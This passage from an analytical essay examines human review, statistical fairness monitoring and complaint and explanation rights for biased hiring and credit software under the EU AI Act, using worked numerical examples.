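At present, critics usually have to show that human oversight failed, and they can do so only after people have been harmed. Green would instead require a public agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to support any planned human oversight with empirical evidence, including experiments. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Austria's employment service, for instance, would have had to show in advance that caseworkers could recognise and correct scores that were too low for women.

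Green objects to treating a reviewer as sufficient reason to adopt a system, but he explicitly rejects abandoning human oversight. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) nevertheless counts him among researchers who would abandon it.

His proposal has two weak points. It is written for governments, and the logistics company has no electorate to ask. The nearest equivalent in the AI Act is probably the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which public bodies and some private deployers must carry out. They must describe their oversight measures in it, but they don't have to test whether the measures work.

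Institutional oversight can also give false assurance. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most, according to the EDPS. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change the algorithm, and when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements. The EDPS treats this as a failure of human oversight. It looks more like a failure of the institutional oversight that Green prefers, although his version would have given somebody the power to reject the algorithm.

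### Testing oversight instead of ticking boxes

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods, from checklists to experiments, for checking in advance whether oversight works. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the reviewer about automation bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers more probing questions for hiring systems, such as whether the interface presents several alternatives instead of a single prediction, and whether more than one person oversees each case. These are good questions for a designer, but a company could answer yes to all of them while its recruiters missed every biased score.

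In an experiment, reviewers would work with the system for a set period while testers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and chose the right outputs to override. The testers could also compare designs, for example by hiding the score from half the recruiters until they had rated the applicant themselves. Walter suggests that the simplest test would compare the outcomes under human oversight with those that would have occurred without it. In an opinion piece for The Parliament Magazine, he asked legislators to make randomised controlled trials part of the assessment that high-risk systems undergo before sale, but they did not include this in the Act.

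The comparison matters because reviewers can both miss the software's mistakes and override its sound outputs. Suppose the company gives a recruiter 200 test files. In 20 of them the software has wrongly rejected a woman because of a career break, and the other 180 outputs are sound. The recruiter corrects 12 of the 20, which looks respectable, but also overrides 18 of the sound ones.

| | Without the recruiter | With the recruiter |
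|---|---|---|
| Biased rejections that stand | 20 | 8 |
| Sound outputs wrongly overridden | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 20 | 26 |

Her review has made the decisions worse overall, and may even have made them worse for women. If 14 of her 18 wrong overrides removed a qualified woman from the shortlist, 22 women would have wrongly lost their places, compared with 20 if the company had followed the software. A test that counted only the errors she caught would not have shown this.

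Cost is an obvious limit of such tests. Langer and colleagues note that companies would need people trained in experimental methods, that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. Small firms would find this hardest. The results can also be imprecise. With only 20 planted errors, a measured detection rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81% (a 95% confidence interval). Planting more errors narrows the range, but recruiters will then come to expect them, which they would not do in a normal week.

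Airports partly address this problem. The EDPS describes screening software that projects fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. AESIA's objection to planting errors in real cases might not apply to invented applicants, who cannot be harmed, provided the employer removes them before they take places on the shortlist.

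Fairness poses a more basic difficulty, because testers need to know which outputs are wrong. They can find out by using two CVs that differ only in a career break, but this works only for a bias that somebody already suspects. If the company knows about the career-break deduction, it should ask the vendor to remove it, not wait for recruiters to catch it. The company most needs to know how its recruiters would deal with a bias nobody has thought of, and a test can only suggest an answer.

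Since neither method is sufficient, Langer and colleagues propose combining them, using experiments where a checklist gives no clear result. The EDPS has since moved some way in this direction with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. It is expressly not a formal test of compliance, but many of its items involve measurement. Under the checklist, institutions should track how many errors reviewers detect and how often they override the system, periodically test reviewers without the system, and have auditors sample the decision logs. However, the checklist sets no minimum detection rate, so an institution can tick the box for measuring its rate even when that rate is very low.

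### The defenders' reply

Defenders of human review can accept most of these facts. They would say that Polish advisers failed because managers overloaded them and told them not to override, so the remedy is to change the managers' instructions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one". Green himself has given them some support by pointing to overseers' schedules, which an employer can change. Discussing the oversight of automated systems such as Gmail's spam protection, he told the Financial Times that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

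The EDPS checklist includes several remedies of this kind, such as a maximum workload per shift, rotation between tasks, and the right to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Under the checklist, an organisation should also respond to a failure by looking for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. If organisations did this, it would address part of Green's worry about blame.

Defenders of human review also ask what would replace the reviewer, since statistics and complaints come too late for an applicant who has just been rejected. Walter cites a real-world study in which people overruled many incorrect recommendations. He concludes that oversight has value where tests show that it works, and that nobody should rely on it where tests show that it doesn't.

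This reply is strong against anyone who wants to abolish reviewers, but weaker against Green and the EDPS, who don't. The EDPS argues that nobody should put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. It also warns that vigilance declines when errors are rare. Together, these points leave the reviewer a narrow role, because the company should not use a system that gives her plenty to correct, and she will find it hard to stay alert when the system is good enough to use. Planted errors and rotation may help, but a company that buys software to save recruiters' time has an incentive to limit both.

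Neither sceptics nor defenders of human review have much evidence from ordinary workplaces. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on the subject is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. Neither side can therefore show how well-supported reviewers would perform in a real personnel department. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the company, because it chose the system and can arrange a test, while the applicant can do neither.

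Some defenders of human oversight also no longer expect one person to do everything. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call it a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but warn that poor design gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They divide the work into at least three layers. A reviewer corrects single outputs as they appear, developers watch the system's behaviour over many cases and redesign or retrain it, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring fairness between groups as longer-term work that uses data collected over days or weeks.

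## The case for monitoring outcomes with statistics

Supporters of statistical monitoring would put that longer-term work first. They see bias as a property of many decisions taken together, which people reviewing decisions one by one will usually miss. If women score lower than equally qualified men month after month, the weaknesses of individual candidates no longer explain the gap, and a spreadsheet is enough to reveal it.

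A test before sale may not settle whether an AI system is fair. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that proving a realistic system fair in advance is often impossible in practice, because it may contain learned components and accept a huge range of inputs. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that the people a system deals with change over time, sometimes because of the system's own earlier decisions. A test on a fixed data set assumes no such change. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out that the vendor may also not know how its customers will use the software, so its tests can be wrong for the setting.

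### Counting 1,000 applicants

Suppose that in one round the logistics company's software selects 300 of 600 men (50%) and 160 of 400 women (40%) for a first telephone interview. The women's rate is 0.80 times the men's, or 10 percentage points lower.

Chance alone produces some gap in almost every round. The standard error measures how large such chance variation typically is, and it depends on the two selection rates (p) and the two numbers of applicants (n):

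SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[0.5 × 0.5/600 + 0.4 × 0.6/400] ≈ 0.032

The standard error is therefore about 3.2 points, and the gap is slightly more than three times as large. If the software had no tendency to favour either sex, a gap at least this wide would occur in about one in 500 rounds. The company can be fairly sure that chance is not the cause, but it is much less sure how large the disparity is. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 4 to 16 points for the gap and from about 0.69 to 0.92 for the ratio.

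If a reviewer sees only 12 of the men and 8 of the women, the difference between their selection rates has a standard error of about 23 points, which is too large for her to conclude anything. In more than a third of such batches, the software would select women at the same rate as men or a higher rate. She would need about 800 files to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The recruiter with the daily quota of 120 reviews that many in seven working days, but she would have to keep a tally by sex, which is already statistical monitoring done by hand.

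### Four ways to measure a difference

The simplest measure is the selection-rate ratio:

P(selected | woman) / P(selected | man) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

The vertical bar means "given that the applicant is". Many computer scientists use the difference between the two rates instead, and call a system fair under "demographic parity" if the difference stays below a chosen tolerance. The 80% benchmark comes from American guidelines issued in 1978.

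Equal error rates, or "equalized odds", take the applicants' real suitability into account. Software meets this standard if it selects suitable women as often as suitable men, and makes the mistake of selecting unsuitable people equally often in both groups:

P(selected | suitable, woman) = P(selected | suitable, man)

P(selected | unsuitable, woman) = P(selected | unsuitable, man)

Calibration concerns the meaning of a score. A score s is calibrated between groups if the people who receive it are equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they belong to:

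P(suitable | score s, woman) = P(suitable | score s, man), for every s

The last measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares applicants within categories such as the type of post. In each category i, the analyst subtracts the women's share of the selected from their share of the rejected, which gives the disparity DDᵢ. She then averages the results, weighting each category by its number of applicants:

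CDD = Σ (nᵢ/n) × DDᵢ

Wachter and colleagues proposed this measure in 2021 to fit the case law of the Court of Justice, in work that Meding calls seminal. It can change the picture completely. In the round of 1,000, women make up 44.4% of the rejected but 34.8% of the selected, a disparity of 9.7 points. Now suppose that the applicants had applied for two kinds of post:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Selection rate |
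|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time posts | 270 of 450 | 120 of 200 | 60% for both |
| Part-time posts | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% for both |
| All posts | 300 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 50% and 40% |

Within each kind of post the disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because half of the women but only a quarter of the men applied for part-time posts, which are harder to get.

That shows the software does not treat women worse within either kind of post, but the company may still have discriminated indirectly. In *Bilka* (1986), the Court of Justice held that disadvantaging part-time workers can be indirect discrimination against women unless the employer has an objective justification. Choosing the categories means judging which differences are legitimate. An analyst who sorted applicants by the length of their career breaks could make the nine-point deduction disappear from the statistics.

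### Why a system cannot satisfy them all

Now suppose that 60% of the male applicants and 40% of the female applicants are suitable, and the software has the same error rates for both groups.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Suitable applicants | 360 | 160 |
| Suitable and selected | 252 (70% of the suitable) | 112 (70% of the suitable) |
| Unsuitable and selected | 48 (20% of the unsuitable) | 48 (20% of the unsuitable) |
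| Selected in total | 300 (50%) | 160 (40%) |
| Suitable share of the selected | 84% | 70% |

The same shortlist of 300 men and 160 women passes the test of equal error rates and has a selection-rate ratio of 0.80. But it fails calibration if one treats "selected" and "rejected" as the only two scores, because a selected man is more likely to be suitable than a selected woman.

The reason is arithmetic. If q is the suitable share of a group, then

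selection rate = 0.70 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

If both groups have the same two error rates, their selection rates can match only if q is also the same. The company could raise women's selection rate to 50% by selecting 40 more women, but it would then select suitable women, unsuitable women or both at a higher rate than the corresponding men. Meding cites proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues that some of these measures are mathematically incompatible. Calibration and equal error rates conflict except in special cases, such as when both groups have the same share of suitable people or the predictions are perfect.

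COMPAS, the software the Wisconsin court allowed in *Loomis*, made this conflict famous. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that the software wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The vendor replied that a given score meant about the same risk in both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending differed between the groups.

In hiring, the suitability figures may come from past managers' ratings and carry those managers' bias. Equal error rates would then have the same flaw as an accuracy test on past decisions, but a vendor could still publish them as proof of fairness. Meding calls this risk "fairness hacking", which means picking whichever measure makes a system look fair.

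### Which legal question each measure fits

| Measure | Legal question it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | Does an apparently neutral tool put one group at a particular disadvantage? | Ignores relevant differences between applicants |
| Conditional demographic disparity | Does the disadvantage remain among applicants in comparable situations? | Depends on which categories the analyst accepts |
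| Equal error rates | Does the tool find suitable people well enough in each group to be an appropriate means? | Needs outcomes that the company lacks for rejected applicants |
| Calibration | Can a reviewer interpret the same score in the same way for each group? | Can hold while far fewer women get through |

Someone claiming indirect discrimination normally starts with the selection-rate ratio and uses the measures further down the table once the employer tries to justify the tool. None of the four measures proves direct discrimination. Better evidence of that would be the tool treating two CVs differently when they differ only in the applicant's sex.

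EU law has no fixed ratio, but the Court of Justice gave some guidance in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a case about a British rule that protected workers against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court did not think these figures showed, on their face, that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men met it. It added that a smaller gap could count if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period, and that national courts should check whether the figures cover enough people and reflect more than chance or a short-term effect. An employer can answer those questions only with records kept over time. The later equality directives use the phrase "particular disadvantage" and do not require statistics.

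### Building a monitor

To monitor outcomes usefully, the company would first log the date, the software version, the score, the software's proposal and the recruiter's final decision for each application. With both the proposal and the decision, an analyst can calculate the ratio before and after human review and see where a gap arises. The analyst also needs the version number because an update can change the software's behaviour. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates (2026)* addresses this by estimating which updated models would keep the same difference in selection rates as the original. In its experiments, the estimates came within 0.005 of the true difference.

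Next the company chooses the groups. It needs to know or estimate which applicants belong to each group, and this can involve specially protected data. Broad groups can hide a problem that affects only a subgroup, such as older women. Meding notes that such combined disadvantages matter more with AI, because models use many characteristics at once, and that it is still unclear how far the Court of Justice recognises them. With small groups, the analyst faces the same difficulty as the reviewer. With 60 older men and 40 older women, a gap of 10 points is only about one standard error. If she tests 20 such groups at the usual 5% level, she should expect one false alarm even when nothing is wrong.

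The company should choose the measure before anyone sees the results, which makes it harder to pick a flattering one. The selection-rate ratio is available the same day, but error rates can't be calculated until someone knows who turned out to be suitable. This delay arose with COMPAS data in *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), where the monitor had to check whether each person reoffended within two years of the first assessment. The FairMon tool lets an analyst write such measures almost as they appear in a textbook. One COMPAS measure takes 13 lines to describe, compared with 30 in the team's earlier work.

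The meaning of a statistic depends on the period it covers. Cano and colleagues distinguish the average outcome so far, which anyone with the log can calculate, from the system's present tendency, which an analyst can only estimate. An applicant complaining about last year needs the average, while a company deciding whether to keep using the software needs the estimate.

An average over the whole history reacts slowly to change. Suppose the software has selected half of 5,000 women, and an update then cuts the rate to 40%. After 400 more women, the overall rate has fallen only to 49.3%, while a window covering the latest 400 shows the full drop. A short window fluctuates more because it contains fewer people, so the company could use both measures.

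Somebody must then set the alert threshold. In FairMon, the analyst enters a tolerance, and the tool issues a warning as soon as the measured gap exceeds it. In batches of 12 men and 8 women, a tolerance of 10 percentage points would trigger a warning roughly two times out of three even if the software treated the sexes identically. FairMon therefore lets the analyst pull early estimates towards an expected value. If she expects a rate of 45% and gives it the weight of 50 applicants, the estimated rates for a result of 6 of 12 men and 3 of 8 women are 46% and 44% instead of 50% and 37.5%. This reduces false alarms but also delays justified ones.

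In large samples, by contrast, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 60,000 men and 40,000 women, a gap of one percentage point would be about three standard errors and so almost certainly real, though the ratio of the two groups' rates would be about 0.98. An alert should therefore require both a gap large enough to matter and good evidence that it exists.

### Looking every week without crying wolf

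Testing for bias repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the software is fair and an analyst checks a separate batch of applicants each week, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, she has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Cano and colleagues call a monitor "pointwise sound" if its error probability is small at each moment, and show that over an unlimited run it will almost surely be wrong at some point. A company that monitors a system continuously needs a "uniformly sound" monitor, which has a small probability of ever being wrong.

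One way to build it is an e-process, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees (2026)* uses for audits where the auditor may stop whenever she likes. An e-process is a running quantity E that never falls below zero. If the software is in fact fair, its expected value is at most 1, whatever rule the analyst uses to decide when to stop. It follows that, for a chosen false-alarm rate α,

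P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the analyst raises the alarm when E reaches 20.

E works like the stake in a bet against the software's fairness. The analyst starts with one euro and bets that the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, against the alternative that it selects 46% of everyone. After each group of three men and two women, she multiplies her stake by one factor for each applicant:

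| Result | Factor |
|---|---|
| Man selected | 0.50 / 0.46 = 1.087 |
| Man rejected | 0.50 / 0.54 = 0.926 |
| Woman selected | 0.40 / 0.46 = 0.870 |
| Woman rejected | 0.60 / 0.54 = 1.111 |

If the software selects both sexes at the same rate, whatever that rate is, she cannot expect to make money. In the round of 1,000 applicants, her one euro grows to about 128 euros. If the results are spread evenly, it passes 20 euros after about 620 applicants, and she can raise the alarm without waiting for the rest. She can check her total after every group of five, for as long as she likes, and the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

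This is a favourable case, since her bet happened to match the real rates exactly. She has to fix the bet before seeing the results it covers, and a poor guess would have earned her less or even lost money. A single test at the end would have given somewhat stronger evidence from the same data, but it would not have let her keep checking as the results came in.

No statistical method removes the need for assumptions about the future. Cano and colleagues show that if a system may change in any way at any time, no monitor can reliably estimate its long-run average. A vendor's assurance that last year's ratio will hold next year is therefore only as reliable as its assurance that neither the software nor the applicants will change.

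Finally, the alert has to reach a person who can investigate it. *Human Oversight*, an engineering guide from aai-institute, links model monitoring to two abilities in Article 14(4), understanding the system's capacities and intervening in its operation. According to the guide, engineers can automate the collection of metrics, but people must interpret them, make the decisions and intervene. At the logistics company, the right person is probably an analyst with access to the logs and to senior managers, since the recruiter with 120 files to read would have no time to investigate. What the company must do about an alert is a separate legal question.

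### A trial on app-store moderation

Monitoring can sometimes be done without the vendor's cooperation. *Monitoring of Static Fairness (2025)* assumes that the system is already in use and that its inner workings are unknown, so it relies only on the system's behaviour. FairMon's developers took a similar approach, using a public database of moderation decisions. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires large platforms to submit a statement of reasons for these decisions, including whether they were automated.

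Baumeister and colleagues compared how often software alone made the Google Play Store's moderation decisions in different languages in December 2025. For Italian and English, the automated share stayed above 90% all month. For German, it fluctuated and often fell below 80%, except at weekends, when it approached 100%. They suggest that the platform may have too few moderators fluent in some languages and may rely on software to fill the gap.

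The weekend pattern would be hard to find by reading individual decisions, and it suggests staffing as a likely cause. But the figures do not show who was worse off. German-speaking users may have benefited from more human attention, or the human moderators may have made more mistakes than the software. Someone would have to check a sample of decisions in each language to find out. The trial is better evidence that outsiders can monitor a large system than that Google Play discriminated against anyone.

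The analysis also depended on unusually good data. Instagram alone submits about 5.5 million records a day to the same database, and the researchers had to filter them before loading to make the work practical. No comparable public database exists for hiring decisions, so an outsider trying to monitor the logistics company would have no data to start from.

### What the AI Act requires providers to measure

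The AI Act's most explicit rules on bias are the duties in Article 10(2)(f) and (g) to examine data for harmful biases and address them. Article 10(3) also requires the data to have "the appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups on whom people will use the system (amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*).

Meding argues that, read strictly, these provisions cover only a system's inputs, so measures designed for outputs do not directly apply. That would be a serious gap, because a vendor can create bias through design choices even when its data is balanced. But the strict reading seems too narrow for testing data, since such data is meant to be run through the system, and the natural way to look for harmful bias is to compare the results by group. Annex IV supports this broader reading. It requires the technical documentation to include metrics for "potentially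 discriminatory impacts", which a vendor would find difficult to provide if it had never calculated selection rates by sex. However, the data provisions and Annex IV both concern the system before sale.

Once the system is in use, the duty in Article 15(4) to reduce feedback loops addresses biased outputs directly, but it applies only if the system continues to learn. A monitor can help by tracking the ratio across training cycles. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and then to 0.80, the software may be learning from its own earlier rejections. The company should also track the number of applicants, because if women hear they stand little chance and stop applying, the ratio may stay at 0.80 while fewer women are hired.

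Some of the data for these statistics can come from the system's logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It sets no minimum content for hiring software's logs, so a log with no information about sex could comply. Under Article 19, in the text compiled by Osborne Clarke, providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is long enough to calculate selection rates but too short to calculate error rates if the company judges new managers after their first year.

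Article 72 imposes the broadest duty. Providers must set up a system, based on a written plan, to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether those systems still comply with the Act. The article does not mention bias or groups, but it seems better to read it as covering them, because Article 9 requires providers to manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and to use the Article 72 data to evaluate new ones. A provider of hiring software can hardly claim that discrimination is unforeseeable. A provider might still argue that it has to monitor only overall accuracy, and the Commission's guidance on these monitoring systems, due in September 2027, could settle the point.

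One practical reason to give this job to the vendor is that it can pool data from many employers. An employer with 20 applicants can conclude nothing from its own figures, but a vendor with 50 such customers has 1,000 applicants to analyse. Pooling may hide a severe bias at one employer, so the vendor should also analyse each larger customer's figures separately. The vendor also needs its customers' data, including their final decisions, but Article 72 does not by itself oblige them to provide it.

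### A standard for measuring bias

The Act leaves the choice of measure open, so much depends on the harmonised standard on bias, prEN 18283. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists a draft dated November 2026. The draft defines "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias, and its scope is wider than the strict reading of Article 10 because it covers bias from the design of an algorithm as well as bias in data.

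The draft standard's scope covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want, according to their own specification of the system. If a vendor's specification includes a deduction for career breaks, the vendor could describe the resulting disadvantage for women as intended, and therefore outside the standard. The scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, which should rule out that reading where the deduction is unlawful, but the employer and the applicant may disagree about whether it is unlawful.

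Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, question whether standards bodies can do this job. A standard that covers hiring, credit and policing may be too vague to guide anyone, while a precise one may suit only some systems. They also doubt that technical committees have the legitimacy to decide what counts as fair. Committees that decide alone take over a political question, but all interested parties may never agree. According to Davis and Schmidt, two technical documents on data and bias that the European bodies had already approved do not address what bias is or how to mitigate it properly. An older technical report from CEN/CLC (2023), the two bodies writing the standard, covers bias in every phase of a system's life, including use, but it is not a harmonised standard.

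The timetable is also tight. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters planned to submit the bias standard to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry. It also reported that the draft on quality management had just failed to win the required approval in its enquiry and had drawn 1,288 comments. The quality management standard came out in October, about nine months after its enquiry closed. If the bias standard takes as long, it could appear only shortly before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, which would leave vendors little time to adjust their monitors. A separate draft on logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. ETUC expects it to support Article 12 at least in part, provided the Commission assesses it positively.

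### Whether a difference is justified

Critics' main objection to monitoring is that nobody can tell from a number alone whether a difference is justified. The ratio of 0.80 could arise because the software penalises career breaks or because more women apply for scarce part-time posts. Meding makes the related point that fairness measures look objective but mean little until somebody relates them to the particular use.

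A reassuring number can also be misleading. The software could select half of the men and half of the women while rejecting women with career breaks and selecting more women without them. A monitor that compared only the sexes would show a ratio of 1.00 and miss the harm to the rejected women.

Supporters can accept all of this and reply that a monitor is meant to start an inquiry, not to decide it. Equality law already uses statistics in this way. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, which can include figures, the employer must prove that there was none. The company would then have to explain the gap, for example by showing that it disappears within each type of post, and defend the categories it used. A recruiter who reads files one at a time is no better placed to judge the justification, because she may not even know that the gap exists.

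The reply is convincing about the statistics, but the company's incentive weakens it. An employer that monitors its software well creates evidence that applicants could use against it, so it has a reason to choose a measure it will pass, set a lenient threshold or define the groups broadly. Rejected applicants cannot check these choices because they do not see the log or the alert.

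## The case for complaints, explanations and public enforcement

Supporters of outside enforcement conclude from this that a company should not make the final decision on whether its own software is biased. The argument is particularly strong for banks, because Article 26(5) treats a bank's duty to monitor a high-risk system as fulfilled if the bank follows the internal governance rules in financial services law.

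Lending is also a field where the AI Act gives affected people more than it gives most job applicants. Suppose that in spring 2028 a woman asks her bank for €15,000 to replace her heating. The bank uses credit software that the vendor first sold after 2 December 2027, so the high-risk rules apply. She scores 570, and the bank normally requires at least 600. The software deducted 40 points because her income fell for 14 months while she was on parental leave. A loan officer looks at the file and confirms the rejection.

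### Finding out that software was involved

Under Article 26(11), the bank must inform her that it is using a high-risk AI system in a decision about her. The duty also covers systems that only assist in a decision, so the bank must inform her even if an officer signed the letter. If it does not, an authority can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

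The article does not specify when the bank must tell her or how prominently. A sentence on page nine of the loan conditions might be enough. Recital 93 adds that the notice should describe the system's purpose and mention the right to an explanation, but a recital does not bind the bank by itself. The notice gives her a reason to ask questions but does not include her score.

### The explanation the bank owes her

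*Article 86* of the AI Act gives her the right to ask the bank to explain its decision. It applies if the bank based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III (other than one for critical infrastructure) and the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. She must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. That last condition seems easy to meet because it depends on her own view, so she does not have to prove discrimination before she knows the reasons.

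The bank must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. In a good reply, the bank would tell her that the software scored her 570 against a threshold of 600, that the officer followed the score, and that the drop in income lowered her score by 40 points. She could work out that she would otherwise have scored 610. She might also spot a mistake, such as a car loan she has already repaid. A poor reply would mention "insufficient income stability", which is accurate but hides the role of parental leave. Article 86 does not specify a level of detail or a deadline.

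Even a good reply covers only her own case, so she will not learn how the bank treated men whose income fell for 14 months. The bank also does not have to reconsider its decision.

The right does not apply where EU or national law restricts it, for instance to protect trade secrets, or to the extent that other EU law already provides the same right. The second exception matters more to her because data protection law already entitles people to an explanation of certain automated decisions. *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) concludes that Article 86 is useful in two situations: when the system uses no personal data, and when it uses personal data but does not play a "determining role" in the decision. A loan application always involves personal data, so she can rely on Article 86 only if the loan officer really exercised judgement.

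Recital 171 describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, but Article 86 itself does not contain that word. If a bank could rely on the recital, very little would remain of the right, because a decision based mainly on the score would usually fall under data protection law and any other decision would fall outside Article 86. It seems better to follow the wording of the article, which requires only that the bank took the decision on the basis of the output.

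Borrowers can also use Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer may ask the lender for an explanation, give their own point of view and request a review of the decision. An applicant would do well to cite all three laws in one letter and let the bank work out which applies.

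The bank may face only a small penalty for refusing her an explanation. In the text compiled by Osborne Clarke, the €15 million maximum fine covers breaches of Article 26 but not Article 86. Member states must set the penalties for other breaches, so the penalty for ignoring her letter may vary by country.

### What BEUC wants from explanations

BEUC, the umbrella organisation of Europe's consumer groups, fears that the right to explanation could become a formality. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it asks the EU for guidelines that tie the explanation to the right to complain. BEUC considers an explanation meaningful only if the consumer can use it to recognise a breach of her rights. She should therefore learn what the system is for, which specific data it used and how the bank got from those data to the result. She should also be able to tell whether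 a person effectively oversaw the system and whether the data were sound.

BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked. A company that believes it owes no explanation should have to give reasons for refusing within a short, clearly defined time. If the explanation suggests a breach, the consumer would take it to an authority as the second step of a clear procedure.

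Recital 171 supports the core of this proposal, since it describes the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights. Other parts go beyond the Act's text. Article 86 covers only the system's role and the main elements of one decision, and a bank may not know whether its vendor examined the training data properly. Explaining decisions without being asked would also be a new duty, and guidelines can encourage the practice but not require it. BEUC seems to anticipate this limit, because it wants legislators to clarify the law if guidelines prove insufficient.

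The Commission may not write such guidelines soon. Article 96 lists topics on which it must issue guidance, including the duties of deployers in Article 26 and the Act's relationship with other EU law, but the list does not name Article 86. The two-step procedure also carries a small risk. At present anyone can complain without first asking for an explanation. If an authority came to expect people to ask first, it could turn away those whose bank never replied.

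### Complaining to an authority

The applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, whether or not she has received an explanation. For a bank, this authority is normally the national financial supervisor. She does not have to show that the infringement harmed her, and organisations can also complain.

The European Commission is the wrong place to send her complaint, because it concerns credit software from an ordinary vendor. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that the Commission has an online form for Article 85 complaints, which can be in any official EU language but not anonymous. The form covers only systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly. These are mainly systems from companies that also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search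 engines.

The national authority must take her complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. According to Shrishak and Pénicaud, it has no general obligation to act on the complaint, and she has no legal standing in any proceedings that follow. They call this at best "a partial right" and advise people who suspect discrimination to go instead to an equality body, a public institution that promotes equal treatment and assists victims. People can use both routes, because the complaint is additional to the remedies they already have, according to *Recital 170* of the Act.

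If the authority acts, it can achieve more than the applicant could. Once it has sufficient reason to think that the software endangers fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system under Article 79. It can inspect the vendor's documentation and data sets, and it can demand the source code if the other evidence has proved insufficient and it needs the code to judge whether the system complies. If it finds a breach, it must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. The Act sets no time limit for the evaluation, so the applicant could wait years for that order.

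Software can comply with the Act and still discriminate. Under Article 82, if a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk to fundamental rights, the authority must consult the relevant rights body and then require measures to remove that risk. An applicant can therefore rely on Article 82 even when the vendor's documents are all in order.

None of this gets her the loan. The authority enforces rules about the system and cannot reverse the bank's decision or award her compensation. Her complaint is most useful to women who apply for loans later, after returning from parental leave.

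### The bank's impact assessment

The bank's assessment under Article 27 should have dealt with her problem before the bank scored her. That article requires some deployers to assess, before first using a high-risk system, how it could affect fundamental rights. The duty applies to bodies governed by public law and to private organisations that provide public services, such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice (Recital 96). The duty also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank must therefore carry out an assessment, but the logistics company in the earlier examples need not, because it is an ordinary private employer.

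| What the bank must describe | What a useful entry would contain |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Whether loan officers see the score before they read the file |
| How long and how often it will use the system | About 20,000 applications a year, with a review after 12 months |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Parents who have recently taken leave, most of them women |
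| The specific risks of harm to them | Rejections caused by a temporary drop in income |
| Human oversight | Who may override a score, and how many files they handle a day |
| Measures if the harm occurs, including governance and complaints | Who reviews a complaint, how fast, and who can suspend the deduction |

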